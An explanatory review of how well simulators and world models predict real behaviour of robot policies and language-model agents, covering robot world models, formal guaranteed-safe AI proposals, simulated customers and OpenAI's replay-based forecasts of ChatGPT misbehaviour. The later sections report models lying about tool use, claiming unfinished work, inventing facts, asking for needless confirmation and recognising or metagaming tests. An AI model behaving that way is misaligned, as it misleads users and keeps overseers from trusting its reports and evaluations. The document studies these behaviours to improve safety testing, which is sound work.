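Davies and colleagues ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in PrimeSim and in a physics simulator called LIBERO. PrimeSim ranked the policies in the same order as LIBERO, with *r* = 0.99, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. Such close success rates are a stronger result than a matching order alone. But LIBERO is also a simulator, so the comparison shows only that PrimeSim can imitate it. If LIBERO's objects are easier to grip than real ones, PrimeSim could have learned the same error.

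A simpler world model, tested in the same way, shows that a high correlation does not guarantee accurate success rates. Its *r* was 0.91, yet it underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18.3 percentage points. The strongest policy succeeded in 85% of attempts in LIBERO but only about 67% in the world model. A developer choosing among good policies needs the model to be accurate for those policies.

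A policy trained inside the simulator that later tests it may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Davies and colleagues trained a policy in PrimeSim for 200 steps and then checked it in LIBERO. Its success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO and from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim. This close match is reassuring for such short training, but longer training would give the policy more opportunity to find errors.

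PrimeSim's judge was a small program that checked each frame and counted the attempt as a success if it classified any frame as showing a completed task. As a hypothetical example, if such a program misclassified one frame in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would pass about 18% of failed attempts that lasted 200 frames. The close match with LIBERO suggests that the single-frame rule did little harm here, but it would be a poor choice for a safety test.

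Google has used the same approach on its Gemini Robotics policies, with a simulator based on its video model Veo. According to Wang and colleagues, this work covers both ordinary situations and ones unlike those in the training data, and assesses safety as well as performance. This is more useful than finding out which policy is best at ordinary tasks, but it is also harder, because a learned model is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues add that such evaluation systems are often closed-source. When they are, outside researchers cannot rerun the tests, the same problem Barbedienne and colleagues found with self-reported claims about driving simulators.

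### A good ranking with the wrong success rates

A simulator can rank policies well and still be badly wrong about how often each one succeeds. The clearest example comes from SimFoundry, which turns a video of a real scene into a physics simulation with solid objects. It is not a learned world model, but the same statistical problem applies to both. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on stacking dishes, in simulation and on a real robot.

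| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883, and the simulator never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A developer who picked the top-ranked policy in simulation would get one that succeeded every time in reality. But the simulator is completely wrong about whether π0 can stack dishes.

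The correlation is also based on only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this high by chance about one time in six. Ranawaka and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks, which is better evidence that the rankings are useful.

The simulator underestimated how well the policies performed at stacking dishes, so its errors there were false alarms. When the task was clearing a table, it overestimated three of the five policies.

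| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 12% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 36% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8% | 28% |
| DreamZero | 16% | 28% |

If a company required a success rate of at least 25%, three policies would pass in simulation, but two of those would fail in reality. The correlation for this task is 0.81, which few people would take as a warning that most of the passes were wrong. Chance may explain some of the differences, but a company making the decision would face the same uncertainty.

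The simulator erred in different directions on different tasks, so the developer cannot correct it by adding the same number of points to every result. Scoring each step of a task separately helps somewhat. When Ranawaka and colleagues did this, the average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and developers could see which step caused the trouble. Scoring by step also fits the FDA's preference for narrow questions.

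These results also show a weakness in the five levels. L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results, but a correlation ignores any constant error. A simulator that overrated every policy by 30 points would still correlate perfectly with real results. This wouldn't matter for ranking policies, but when the simulator is used to decide whether a policy is safe enough, L4 should also require the developer to compare the simulated and real success rates and count the false clearances.

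### Adding a few real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a small number of paired trials. In a paired trial, the developer runs the policy from the same starting situation in simulation and in reality. The developer uses these pairs to estimate the simulator's error and correct the result of the many simulated runs.

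In a hypothetical test, a policy succeeds in 70% of several thousand simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 72 times in simulation and 60 times in reality, so the simulated success rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from 70% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 58%.

A more general form of the correction lets the developer choose how heavily to rely on the simulator:

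estimate = *R* + λ(*S*<sub>all</sub> − *S*<sub>pairs</sub>)

*R* is the real success rate in the paired trials (60%), *S*<sub>pairs</sub> is the simulated rate in the same trials (72%), and *S*<sub>all</sub> is the rate in all the other simulated runs (70%). With λ = 1, the estimate is the 58% above. With λ = 0, it uses only the real results and is 60%.

This formula is useful because a poor simulator doesn't bias the answer. If the developer picks the paired situations at random from the same set as the others, *S*<sub>all</sub> and *S*<sub>pairs</sub> measure the same thing, so the difference between them is zero on average. The difference only corrects for which situations happened to be picked. In the example, the 100 paired situations were slightly easier than usual for the simulated robot, and presumably for the real one too, so the formula lowers the estimate a little.

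How much this improves the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between the simulated and real results of paired trials. With unlimited simulation and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with the real trials alone, so *n* real trials combined with simulation give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) real trials without it.

| ρ | What 100 real trials are worth |
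|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

For a policy that succeeds half the time in both settings, simulation and reality agree in 95% of the pairs when ρ = 0.9 and in 65% when ρ = 0.3. With 65% agreement, the simulator adds the equivalent of only ten real trials to the 100.

These figures assume unlimited simulated runs and a well-chosen λ. With only 1,000 extra simulated runs, the 526 falls to about 380. A bad choice of λ can make the estimate worse than one made without simulation. At ρ = 0.3, if a developer always subtracted the full error, as in the first example, 100 real trials would be worth only about 71.

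The ρ in this formula is not the *r* that RoboWorld and PrimeSim report. Their *r* compares the average scores of different policies, whereas ρ compares individual trials of one policy. The two can be completely different. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60 of 100 trials both in simulation and in reality:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 36 | 24 |
| Simulated failure | 24 | 16 |

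The averages match, but the real robot succeeds 60% of the time whether the simulated one succeeded or failed. The simulated result of a trial therefore doesn't help predict the real one, and ρ is zero. If eight policies all behaved like this, each with its own success rate, *r* would be 1, but the simulator would still add no information to any policy's paired trials. Anyone who put an *r* of 0.99 into the formula in place of ρ would conclude that 100 real trials were as informative as about 5,000.

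Developers could easily report ρ. Davies and colleagues ran every policy from the same 300 starting positions in PrimeSim and LIBERO, so their design already produces pairs, although to report ρ, one run in each pair would have to be on a real robot. Jeon and colleagues started their simulated runs from the opening images of real trials, so they could pair many of those runs with the real trials.

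Even a perfect simulator may have a low ρ. If a robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same starting position because of tiny differences in how it grips the cup, neither a second real trial nor a simulated one would reliably predict the result of the first. The simulator could still give the correct success rate, and enough paired trials would confirm it.

SureSim can use a simulator that is consistently wrong, because the developer can estimate the error from the pairs and subtract it. The scheme for heart leads instead gives virtual patients less weight when they disagree with real ones. SureSim therefore suits a simulator like the one that rated π0 at 34%. In that case, though, ρ cannot be calculated, because the real robot succeeded every time and its results didn't vary.

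The correction also applies only to one policy in one set of conditions. A retrained policy may choose actions that were rare in the world model's training data, and the old pairs don't show how the simulator handles them. The developer therefore needs new real trials after every important update. These are practical for a robot arm on a table, but for a car they are possible only with manoeuvres that engineers can stage safely.

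Rare failures are the hardest case, as they were for the heart leads. If a policy does something dangerous in 1% of real trials, 100 paired trials have about a 37% chance of including no example of it, and would then provide no evidence on whether the simulator would have shown it. More simulated runs don't solve this if the world model has never learned what the failure looks like. Some researchers therefore want to replace sampled runs with a mathematical proof that covers every situation in the model, though the proof would still depend on the model being accurate.

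## Could a proof about a world model replace testing?

A proof about a world model can replace simulated runs, but not the real-world measurements that show whether the model is right. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using such proofs for AI systems that could do serious harm. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings, which engineers may write by hand or have a machine learn.
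- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

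### A correct proof that clears an unsafe system

In an example with invented numbers, an insulin controller gives one unit each hour if blood sugar is 100 mg/dl or more, and otherwise gives nothing. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 70 mg/dl. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 25 mg/dl within the hour, and nothing else lowers it.

Suppose the patient's blood sugar starts at 75 or above. If it is at least 100, the controller gives one unit, and an hour later the level is at least 75. If it is below 100, the controller gives nothing, so the level doesn't fall. Either way the level is at least 75 after an hour, so the same argument applies to every later hour. The proof is correct, and a million simulated runs of this model would not find a failure.

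Then the patient goes for a run, which lowers blood sugar by another 40 mg/dl in an hour. A patient who started at 100 ends at 100 − 25 − 40 = 35, which is dangerously low. The result is a false clearance, even though the proof contains no mistake.

The proof is verification in the product-engineering sense, since it shows that the controller meets its specification. Engineers still have to validate the model against real patients and check that the specification covers what patients need. A controller that never gives insulin would meet this specification but would leave a person with type 1 diabetes severely ill.

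Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example of how narrow a proof can be. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

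### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table lists some of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
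| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges use their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The learned video models used to test robots and cars are at level 1 of the world-model scale. At level 4, engineers would prove that their model follows soundly from the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but describes them as still hard to build.

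For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or higher, but no level on the scale for world models explicitly requires engineers to validate the model by comparing its predictions with new measurements. A model could rank high because experts had audited it and still leave out exercise.

### How accurate the model has to be

The proposal does allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

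(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the model of a shuttle bus makes ten predictions a second, or 36,000 an hour. For the proof to hold for an hour with 99% probability, the model can be wrong at most about once in 3.6 million predictions.

The formula doesn't give ε, which has to come from validation. If the only evidence is recorded driving in which the model made no errors, engineers need about 300 hours of it to be 95% confident of that error rate. If they count every model error as potentially fatal, they would need 30 million hours to reach the EU's example target for deaths, the same as for road testing without any proof.

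The proof could still save work. Engineers could validate the model partly on recordings of other vehicles, including ones with human drivers, and well-tested physics could justify a lower ε than the recordings alone. They could also reuse the model when the driving software changes, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of reuse to make later guarantees take less work. Reuse works only if the new software keeps to conditions in which the model is accurate.

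### Objections and replies

Dickson argues that the most serious AI risks involve people, whose bodies and minds nobody can model precisely. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate years of activity in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of activity in a single, very simple cell.

A co-author of the proposal answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, which means that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model can set a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, with a range of possible behaviors, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them.

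This would prevent the false clearance of the insulin controller, but it might also prevent any controller from passing. Suppose the model allows exercise to lower blood sugar by up to 40 mg/dl in any hour. Two hours of exercise could then take a patient from 110 to 30 without any insulin, so no controller that can only give insulin would pass. To get a proof, engineers would have to add an assumption, such as that the patient eats sugar when an alarm sounds. The guarantee would then depend on what the patient does, and engineers would have to validate that assumption too.

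The reply applies the same idea to viruses. Researchers would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but the question is much narrower and easier to answer. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA, and a check on how viruses enter cells would miss this.

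The co-author concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. An agent that handles one customer's complaint is therefore a bad candidate. The approach suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, including ones where the behavior of many people averages out.

AI models may also be too large to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The proposal avoids much of this problem by checking the system's outputs instead of its internal workings. On the shuttle, a simple braking program could serve as a backup. Before each action, the verifier would check that the backup could still stop the shuttle safely afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup would take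 over immediately. Engineers would need proofs about the braking program and the next few moments, but not about the neural network that drives the shuttle.

This answer works well for a vehicle that can stop, but less well for a software agent, which may have no way to undo a payment or recall an email.

Specifications are also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute can become unreliable once an AI system optimizes for it. The co-author proposes naming the states that a particular application must avoid and setting performance requirements separately. An upper limit on blood sugar would rule out the controller that never gives insulin, but someone has to notice that the specification lacks that limit.

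Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The co-author replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since a doctor who read the assumption "nothing else lowers blood sugar" would object at once. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong for years, as they were in the 2008 diabetes simulator.

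### The UK research programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check the work of powerful AI systems in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for using powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

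The programme has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser, as director. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in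 late 2027.

ARIA changed course for reasons other than a failure of the mathematics, but the change leaves less evidence than planned on whether the approach works for physical systems, where validating the model is hardest. Software is an easier place to start, because a program already consists of formal rules. Ammann cites an earlier US military project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

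The current funding call for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme combines proofs with tests. It invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and requires them to state which attacks and assumptions the proofs cover. A separate team will then try to break each verified system. This makes sense because an attacker can ignore the assumptions.

### Certifying parts of an agent's own world model

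Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model separate from the agent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the agent's own world model, meaning the predictions implied by its choices. The researchers call their method *structural certification*.

The researchers certify only parts of this model because no agent is good at everything. They prove that, under their assumptions, an imperfect agent cannot stay close to the best possible performance on goals of every length. An agent that is 90% as likely as the best possible agent to complete a task once is only about 35% as likely to complete it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). They therefore look at one *transition* at a time, meaning the probability that a particular action in a particular situation has a particular result.

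Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a key in 73% of attempts, and a tester wants to know whether the robot's choices reflect this. The tester offers it pairs of goals, such as exactly six successes in nine attempts or exactly seven. The two goals require different first actions, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. A robot that knows the true rate will choose seven over six, and also seven over eight. If *r* is the number at which it first prefers the lower goal, the estimate is

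(*r* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) = (7 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 0.75

where *n* is the number of attempts. For a certified transition, the difference between this estimate and the true probability *P* is at most

1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

Here δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible performance on these goals. If δ is zero, the error in the example is at most 0.05. If δ is 0.1, meaning the agent is at least 90% as good as the best possible one, the limit is about 0.087. Goals with 100 attempts lower it only to about 0.031, because the second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

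The method has several demanding assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations and actions, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent can reach any situation from any other, and can observe its situation fully.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The tester already knows the true probability of the transition, or has a very good estimate of it.

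The last assumption means that structural certification still requires validation. The tester uses the true probability of a transition as the comparator and certifies the transition only if that probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. The researchers also prove that an agent's behavior alone can be consistent with a false model of the world.

They tested the method on small simulated grids and a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions in the maze, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. The conditions favored the method because the researchers had built the agents to plan with an explicit world model. The results provide little evidence about language models, which may not plan this way.

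Lu and colleagues call the result a "scoped" audit. They make no claim about uncertified transitions, where they cannot tell whether an agent fails because its world model is wrong or because it plans badly. The certificate applies only to transitions that someone can check in a trusted test environment, and extending it to an unknown environment requires further assumptions.

An accurate world model doesn't make an agent safe, since an agent with an exact model of how a door works can still open it when it shouldn't. The method would also be hard to apply to an agent that deals with people. A tester can measure how often a gripper picks up a key, but nobody can list every situation a customer-service agent might face, and customers don't accept a refund offer with a fixed probability.

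## How well do simulated users and tools predict what language-model agents do in real use?

Simulated tests give a rough idea of how a language-model agent will behave with real users, but the errors can be large and often make the agent look better than it is. The best evidence comes from OpenAI researchers, who forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against real use. Evidence on other kinds of simulation is thinner, partly because the data used to check them are weaker.

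| Kind of simulation | How it works | Comparator | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer | A language model plays the user | People doing the same tasks | Success rates, behaviour and ratings |
| Imitated software tool | A program or language model makes up the tool's responses | Runs with the real tool | Whether a judge can tell the two apart |
| Text world model | A trained model predicts what the software will return | Recorded responses from real software | Quality of individual predictions |
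| Replayed conversation | A new model answers a message that a real user sent to an older model | Conversations after release | Rates of 20 unwanted behaviours |

### Simulated customers and real people

Much of the research on simulated customers uses τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent can access a company's database and must follow the company's policies, for example on returns. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

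*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-4o, changing only the model that played the customer. On the retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a company required a 70% success rate, the choice of simulator could decide whether the agent passed.

The researchers then replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They rated the difficulty of retail tasks by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, and chose three tasks at each of the six levels, from none to all five. The agent's simulated success rate on these 18 tasks therefore averaged 50%. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time.

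The overall difference was only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. The average gap across the six levels of simulated success, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the first gap. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. The task selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so chance would tend to push a repeat result up. But each level had only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of a gap.

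The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who speak Standard American English, but in only 39.4% of attempts by Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance. The simulated customer produced a single success rate for everyone, whereas the diabetes simulator has a varied cohort.

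Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, all 165 tasks and 31 language models as simulated customers. They found that the simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. These customers tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where a person might have complained. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above its rate with people.

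They also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembles people. The score averages six parts. Four compare the simulated customer's behavior with people's: communication style, how it gives information, how it asks for clarification, and how it reacts to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, and how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another.

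| Who played the customer | Resemblance to people | Average gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 22.0 points |

GPT-4o predicted success rates almost as well as a second group of people did, even though it was poor at imitating how people write. GPT-5.1 had a higher overall score, but the gap between its predicted success rates and the real ones was nearly twice as large. The driving models in the earlier study showed a similar reversal: the better-looking model was worse at following commands. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will succeed should therefore look at this gap before the overall score. The gap is still limited for safety testing because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so it can't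 show how many of the errors were false clearances.

HumanLike-7B is one of four models in the comparison that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, and none of the four scored above 67.2. Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's estimate of how human-like people would find the agent was too high by 55% of the rating scale.

The human participants used for comparison in both studies were also playing a part, following written instructions about someone else's order or flight. A person whose own flight has been cancelled may be angrier, remember the details less clearly or give up sooner. The studies therefore show how well a language model replaces a recruited participant, which is easier than replacing a real customer.

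The scoring can also be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct result in those tasks was an unchanged database. Such a pass would falsely clear the agent even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a real one.

Caban argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring multiply. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, the final score keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of it. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it may be too pessimistic, because errors in different stages can cancel out, as in an assembled driving simulator. His stronger point is that agreement among several judges who read the same unrealistic conversation doesn't make the conversation realistic.

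### Imitated tools and text world models

Developers often test agents with mock tools, which return plausible responses without changing real orders or files. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) built mock tools for testing customer-service agents at a shop and an education company. In one case, a simulated student tries to move an exam less than an hour before it starts and gets the error message the real website would show.

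The toolkit scores realism automatically by having a language model judge whether each simulated message fits the profile, goal and background knowledge given to the simulator. This mostly checks whether the simulator followed its instructions. It is closer to verification than validation, because it doesn't compare the messages with those of real students. The toolkit also counts the different faults it finds in the agent. The count is useful for debugging, since one realistic failure is enough to show a fault, but it doesn't measure how often real users would run into each fault.

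A *text world model* can imitate many tools at once. Given the history of an interaction and the agent's latest action, it predicts the resulting web page, command output or reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one that covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, phone apps and computer terminals. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions. A tester can set unusual conditions, such as a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, and the model will generate the error messages that an installation would produce.

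The comparator is strong because the team tests the model's predictions against recorded responses from real software. The records come from five leading AI models working on nine existing benchmarks, and a judge scores each prediction on five aspects of quality. However, these scores don't measure whether an agent that passes a whole task in the simulation would also pass it on a real computer.

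Small errors add up over a long task. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some text world models predict about 99% of single steps correctly in simple, structured environments. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 50-step task would have only about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none. Some errors would be harmless, but if a simulated terminal wrongly reports that a backup succeeded, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file could pass the test.

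The Qwen team mainly uses its model to train agents, and reports that adding simulated practice improved the agents' results on several benchmarks. A simulator used for training can have errors that would be unacceptable in a safety test, because the developer can still test the trained agent on real software.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers published the closest equivalent so far to validating a medical model against patient outcomes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid inventing users altogether. Their method has five steps:

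1. They take a random sample of messages that people sent to the current ChatGPT model, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. A language model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it becomes the forecast.
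5. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. In one of these, "calculator hacking", the model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search.

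The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the main test because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. They registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts after the release, still without having looked at the results.

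The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
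| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The real rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. A developer who saw that forecast could have fixed the problem before release.

Over several releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes, those in which a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. On the behaviours that both methods cover, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult real messages that had made earlier models misbehave.

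However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The researchers had predicted that the forecasts would be better, and they report that the data don't support this. The simulation did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This advantage for larger changes is of limited use because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

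The size and direction of the errors are more worrying. Five forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 cases per 100,000, the model would have passed in simulation but exceeded the limit more than threefold in real use. Unlike the scheme for heart leads, these forecasts have no protection against underestimates.

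Over three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the robot simulators, a high correlation doesn't rule out serious errors. The real rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a forecast can be off by a factor of three and still put most behaviours in roughly the right order.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on messages from its own real conversations. Since the users' messages came from the model's real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation itself. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect it arose mainly because the software that generated the simulated replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, a problem they say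 they have since fixed. A developer can run the same check before a release on the current model, whose real rates are already known.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a short track record. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only important new kind that the researchers know of in these releases, and they found afterwards that their audit would have caught it. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch rare faults.

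### Do the replayed conversations look like tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it does in real use. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, another monitor searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model's answers will be checked or scored.

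| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about checks or scoring | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three measures. This is a large improvement on conventional tests, which are often recognizable as tests because they include exam-style questions or ask for a file named something like "solution.py". The comparison covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the messages came from real users. An agent that uses tools has more opportunities to notice something artificial, because the tools' responses have to be simulated too.

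### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents that write software are much harder to replay. One task can involve hundreds of commands, and each may depend on files or websites that have changed since. The unreleased model also can't use the real systems, because it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

The researchers therefore had a language model imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another language model was then shown one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to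 the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against a judge based on the same model, GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice things that this one missed. The agent can also behave differently in a simulated session that looks real. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulated sessions as in the real ones, which is more reassuring. The paper also forecasts rates for the next model, GPT-5.5, but gives no real rates to compare them with.

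### How far this resembles medical validation

Of the types of evidence the FDA lists, this study is closest to population-based validation, because it compares rates across many conversations and doesn't follow individual users. The comparator is unusually good because it consists of real people using the released product. Few medical models can be compared with hundreds of thousands of real cases within weeks.

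One weakness is that similar grading models produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If they miss a subtle kind of lie before release, they will probably miss it after release too, and the two rates will agree. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but some of them rely on the tested model's written reasoning, which may become a less reliable guide to its intentions. The study also measures bad replies rather than harm to users, much as the flow-diverter trial measured blood flow rather than sealed aneurysms.

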